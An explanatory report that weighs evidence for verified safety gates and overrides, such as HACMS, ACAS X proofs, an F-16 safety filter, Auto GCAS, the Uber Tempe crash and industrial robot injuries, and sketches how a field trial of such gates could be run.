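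HACMS therefore provides good evidence that a verified gate can survive next to hostile software, but it tested security, not collision avoidance. The geofence would let the helicopter hit a mast inside the permitted area. The red team also had no physical access, the researchers assumed the hardware worked correctly, and an attacker could still have jammed the quadcopter's radio.

Fisher and colleagues also describe a comparison of verified and unverified compilers. John Regehr, who had no part in writing the compilers, tested various C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, but they were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, Regehr had found no program that the verified middle of CompCert translated incorrectly, although he had found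 such errors in every other compiler he tested. A gate's checker must also be compiled, so its compiler is part of the trusted base.

### Half a trillion cases in an aircraft warning system

ACAS X is a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS, the warning system on today's airliners. It advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. The pilot flies the manoeuvre, so ACAS X is not a gate, but researchers have analysed its advice with the methods a gate would use.

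ACAS X uses a large table of scores to select its advice. The scores include a large penalty for coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of another aircraft and a small penalty for issuing an advisory, so the table trades missed hazards against false alarms. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) reports that the table has more than 29 million regions and gives rise to at least half a trillion cases. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer consider it infeasible to verify the system directly.

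Earlier researchers, including Mitsch and Platzer, avoided this problem by using KeYmaera X to prove which starting positions and speeds are safe for each advisory, then comparing these safe regions with the table.

Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other at the same height, and one receives advice to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The specification allows the pilot five seconds to react and assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of *g*. The aircraft then takes 3.1 seconds to reach the required climb rate, gaining 39 feet, and another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 of the 100 feet it needs. The advice is safe only if the other aircraft is at least 10.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet. If they close at 800 feet per second, they must be about 9,000 feet (2.7 km) apart when the pilot receives the advice.

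The comparison showed that parts of the table are provably safe. It also produced counterexamples, situations in which a pilot could follow the advice and still come too close to the other aircraft. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, the researchers' project page, confirms that some of the advice in the version they examined conflicted with the theorem. That version was still under development, so the counterexamples don't necessarily apply to later ones. They still show that a proof can expose hazards in software that somebody else designed before anyone encounters them in flight.

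The original proofs assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. In the example, if it also starts to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the two aircraft may never separate. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore treated the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may change course and even make things worse. They proved that the first pilot can still avoid a collision under certain conditions, including a limit on how sharply the other aircraft can manoeuvre, because a sufficiently agile aircraft could always cause a collision.

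*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes a similar limit for learned versions of the table. Julian (2019) proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain bounds, but relaxing those bounds led to potentially unsafe encounters.

*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which returns to these models, notes that the pilot's response is another assumption. In the example, a pilot who takes ten seconds to react has gained only about a foot by the time the aircraft are too close. Eurocontrol, which oversees European airspace, studied 1,184 TCAS alerts over 12 months and found that only 38% of the pilots followed the correct procedure, according to Air Freight News' *Pilots mishandle mid-air crash warnings, European report finds*. The figure is for TCAS, and a wrong response seldom ends in a collision,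 but it shows how often an assumption about human behaviour can fail. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew obeyed a controller's instruction to descend when TCAS was telling them to climb.

### A safety filter on a fighter jet

A gate connected to the controls doesn't depend on the pilot's compliance. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter of this kind on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. It is a control barrier function with a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The software repeatedly simulates that turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates the smallest safety margin *h* along the way. It then sends the aircraft the command

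(1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

where *λ* = e^(−*βh*) while *h* is positive, *β* is a constant, and *λ* = 1 once the margin has gone. Suppose the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 40 degrees per second and the backup manoeuvre calls for 20 degrees per second the other way. With *λ* at 0.5, the aircraft still rolls towards the area, but at only 10 degrees per second. With *λ* at 0.9, it rolls away at 14 degrees per second.

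Unlike a cart, a jet can't fall back on stopping. A level turn at bank angle *φ* subjects the pilot to 1/cos *φ* times normal gravity and has a radius of *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*). At 75 degrees, which the aircraft reached in one test, the pilot experiences 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit the researchers had set. A jet flying at 200 m/s straight towards the forbidden area would need at least 1.1 km to make this turn, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank.

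In September 2024 the researchers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School ran 14 tests over five flights. The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, sometimes several at once. By the researchers' count, the filter passed every test. For example, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly past both limits.

The g-force exceeded its limit several times, by a fraction of a g. The researchers had limited only the command, because in their simplified model the aircraft responds to a command with a slight lag and never overshoots. The real aircraft did overshoot, which is how a wrong world model undermines a proof, and this happened even though the researchers knew the aircraft well. They suggest a larger margin or a better model of the controls.

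The filter also began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the filter. The researchers don't give a rate for unnecessary interventions. Fourteen tests are too few to establish a low failure rate, since a filter that failed one test in five would still pass all 14 about 4% of the time. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops such filters commercially.

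These tests used a human pilot, so they are only indirect evidence about learned controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would steer an aircraft back into formation. A runtime monitor would enforce a geofence and prevent collisions, with a safety pilot ready to take over. The plan includes tests in which a scripted controller replaces the network. This is sensible because a script can deliberately fly at the other aircraft, whereas a well-trained network might rarely trigger the monitor. The paper reports no results from such a flight test. Singletary and colleagues also list neural-network taxiing among the successes of runtime assurance, but they give no figures.

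### An override that has saved pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began using on F-16s in 2014, has the best field record. A pilot in a hard turn can lose consciousness or become disoriented and fly into the ground. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

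On its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL article gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. AFRL also estimates that flying a working aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. By those estimates, it could prevent almost three-quarters of all F-16 fatalities.

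Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. This is easier to judge for an unconscious pilot in a dive than for most near misses, so the counts are probably reasonable. They don't include false stops, though the designers took these seriously and ranked "do not impede" the pilot above avoiding collisions.

Auto GCAS has the same structure as a proof gate, since it can overrule a controller that nobody can verify. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as an example of runtime assurance and notes that it contains no machine learning. AFRL says the system went through flight tests, so its saves are evidence for a well-tested override. They aren't evidence for formal proof, because AFRL's count doesn't show whether any proof contributed to them.

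### Ranking the evidence

The table shows how the main tests measure up against the four conditions, with the strongest evidence first. Evidence from real operation and from hazards the designers didn't choose counts most.

| Evidence | Hazards chosen by outsiders | Both errors counted | Comparison without the gate | Real operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Yes, they arose in flight | Saves only | Indirect, with past crashes | Yes |
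| HACMS | Yes, by the red team | Successful attacks only | Yes, with the original vehicles | Test flights |
| Pek and Althoff's recorded drives | Yes, they arose in traffic | False stops only | No | Recordings only |
| RoboGuard | Partly, an attack program reworded requests | Yes | Yes | Simulation and a test robot |
| F-16 safety filter | No | No | No | Test flights |
| Certified control | No | No | No | Model car and recordings |

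The order of the middle rows is debatable. If error rates mattered most, RoboGuard might rank higher, and SafeGate's comparison with other systems would also do well. The table omits the ACAS X analysis because it examined a design on paper rather than a gate in operation.

The evidence is strongest for a simple override against an easily defined danger, and weakest for certified control, in which the controller must supply evidence with each action. The Air Force has had more than a decade to collect results from Auto GCAS, while certified control has had only a few small trials, so this difference doesn't show that certificates work badly.

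### What a gate could have done in Tempe

Accident reports describe hazards that no gate designer chose. The most detailed one for a self-driving car is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which investigates the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe and includes a second-by-second record of what Uber's software detected.

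| Time before impact | Speed | What the software concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 45 mph | An unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object |
| 2.5 s | 45 mph | A bicycle travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | A bicycle in the car's path; an emergency |
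| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Still an emergency; an alarm sounds |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. After recognising the emergency, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to. It was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid the crash altogether, so it then planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

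Suppose the car had also had a gate based on stopping distance, with a delay of 0.25 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the hardest that Uber's software allowed. At 44 mph the car would have needed about 33 m to stop, so the gate would have had to act about 1.7 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software still classified her as a bicycle in the next lane, so a gate that relied on this prediction would have let the car continue.

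A gate that stopped for any object in the car's lane, whatever its classification, would have acted 1.5 seconds before impact. That is slightly too late to stop, but braking would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, and the car's later arrival might have given the woman time to get out of the way. A gate based on reachable sets would have acted earlier, because a person in the next lane can step in front of the car within two seconds. It would also have braked for many cyclists who stayed in their own lane.

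The following sorting of causes is an inference from the investigators' findings. They didn't consider proof gates.

| Cause or contributing factor | Relation to a motion gate |
|---|---|
| The software held back emergency braking, then chose a gradual slowdown | Covered, if the gate can brake on its own |
| Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking | Covered only if nobody can disable the gate as well |
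| The software kept changing its classification and discarding her path | Outside the model, if the gate uses the same software |
| The software made no provision for crossing away from a crosswalk | Outside the model, or outside the rule if the rule assumes lawful behaviour |
| The operator was looking at her phone, and Uber supervised operators poorly | Outside the rule |

Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did without giving way. The car could therefore have had a correct proof of legal safety, the property Pek and colleagues verify, and still have killed her.

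The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. A gate doesn't make operators more attentive, but it can still protect people when an operator is distracted, so it can sometimes prevent harm even when its rule doesn't cover the cause.

Volvo's own braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, the system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and the same model of car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. As with Auto GCAS, the benefit came from an override that could act on its own. Uber left Volvo's system switched on when it resumed testing.

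The crash also shows the limits of relying on mileage. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

### Injuries from industrial robots

Factory accidents are a different test because industrial robots mostly work in known surroundings and injure people at close range. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 that injured operators during robot-related tasks. Of these, 355 happened in manufacturing and 14 in services and construction. The annual number ranged from 27 to 49.

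These totals don't show how many injuries a gate would have prevented, because that depends on how each one happened. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites American injury data in which severe finger injuries, including amputations, were common with stationary robots, and people often got pinched or pinned.

Injury records may not show whether a gate would have covered an accident. For example, three hypothetical accidents might all be recorded as a crushed hand or foot. In the first, an arm swings into a worker who has reached into its workspace. A gate such as SARA shield covers this accident, provided that the gate's sensors track the worker's hand. In the second, the arm presses a component into place while the worker's fingers are hidden behind it, so the gate's model of the scene doesn't include the danger. In the third, the gripper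 drops a heavy component on the worker's foot, which a rule that limits only the arm's own movement doesn't cover.

An investigator who wants to know whether gates prevent injuries would need to record each injury along with what the robot's sensors detected, which command the robot was carrying out, and whether it was in manual mode for maintenance.

### What a field trial would need

The checks on individual movements described in earlier sections ran on research cars, laboratory arms and simulated robots. A trial on a working commercial fleet could supply the missing counts. A company could first let the gate record its decisions without acting on them. Reviewers who hadn't seen those decisions would then judge the same situations, including any accidents and near misses, from video and sensor data.

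Such a trial would need many hazards. If the gate missed none of 300, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the gate misses fewer than 1% of similar hazards. If each robot meets one hazard in 20 shifts, 50 robots would take about 120 shifts to encounter 300. False stops would be much quicker to measure, because ordinary work includes thousands of safe movements every shift.

Recording alone can't show what happens after the gate intervenes. A robot that stops in an aisle may cause a forklift to swerve, and staff may learn to step in front of robots that always stop. So the company would also have to switch the gate on for some robots, chosen at random, and compare injuries, near misses and completed work between robots with and without it. Those without it would need to keep their existing emergency stops and speed limits, so that the trial measures what the gate adds to them.
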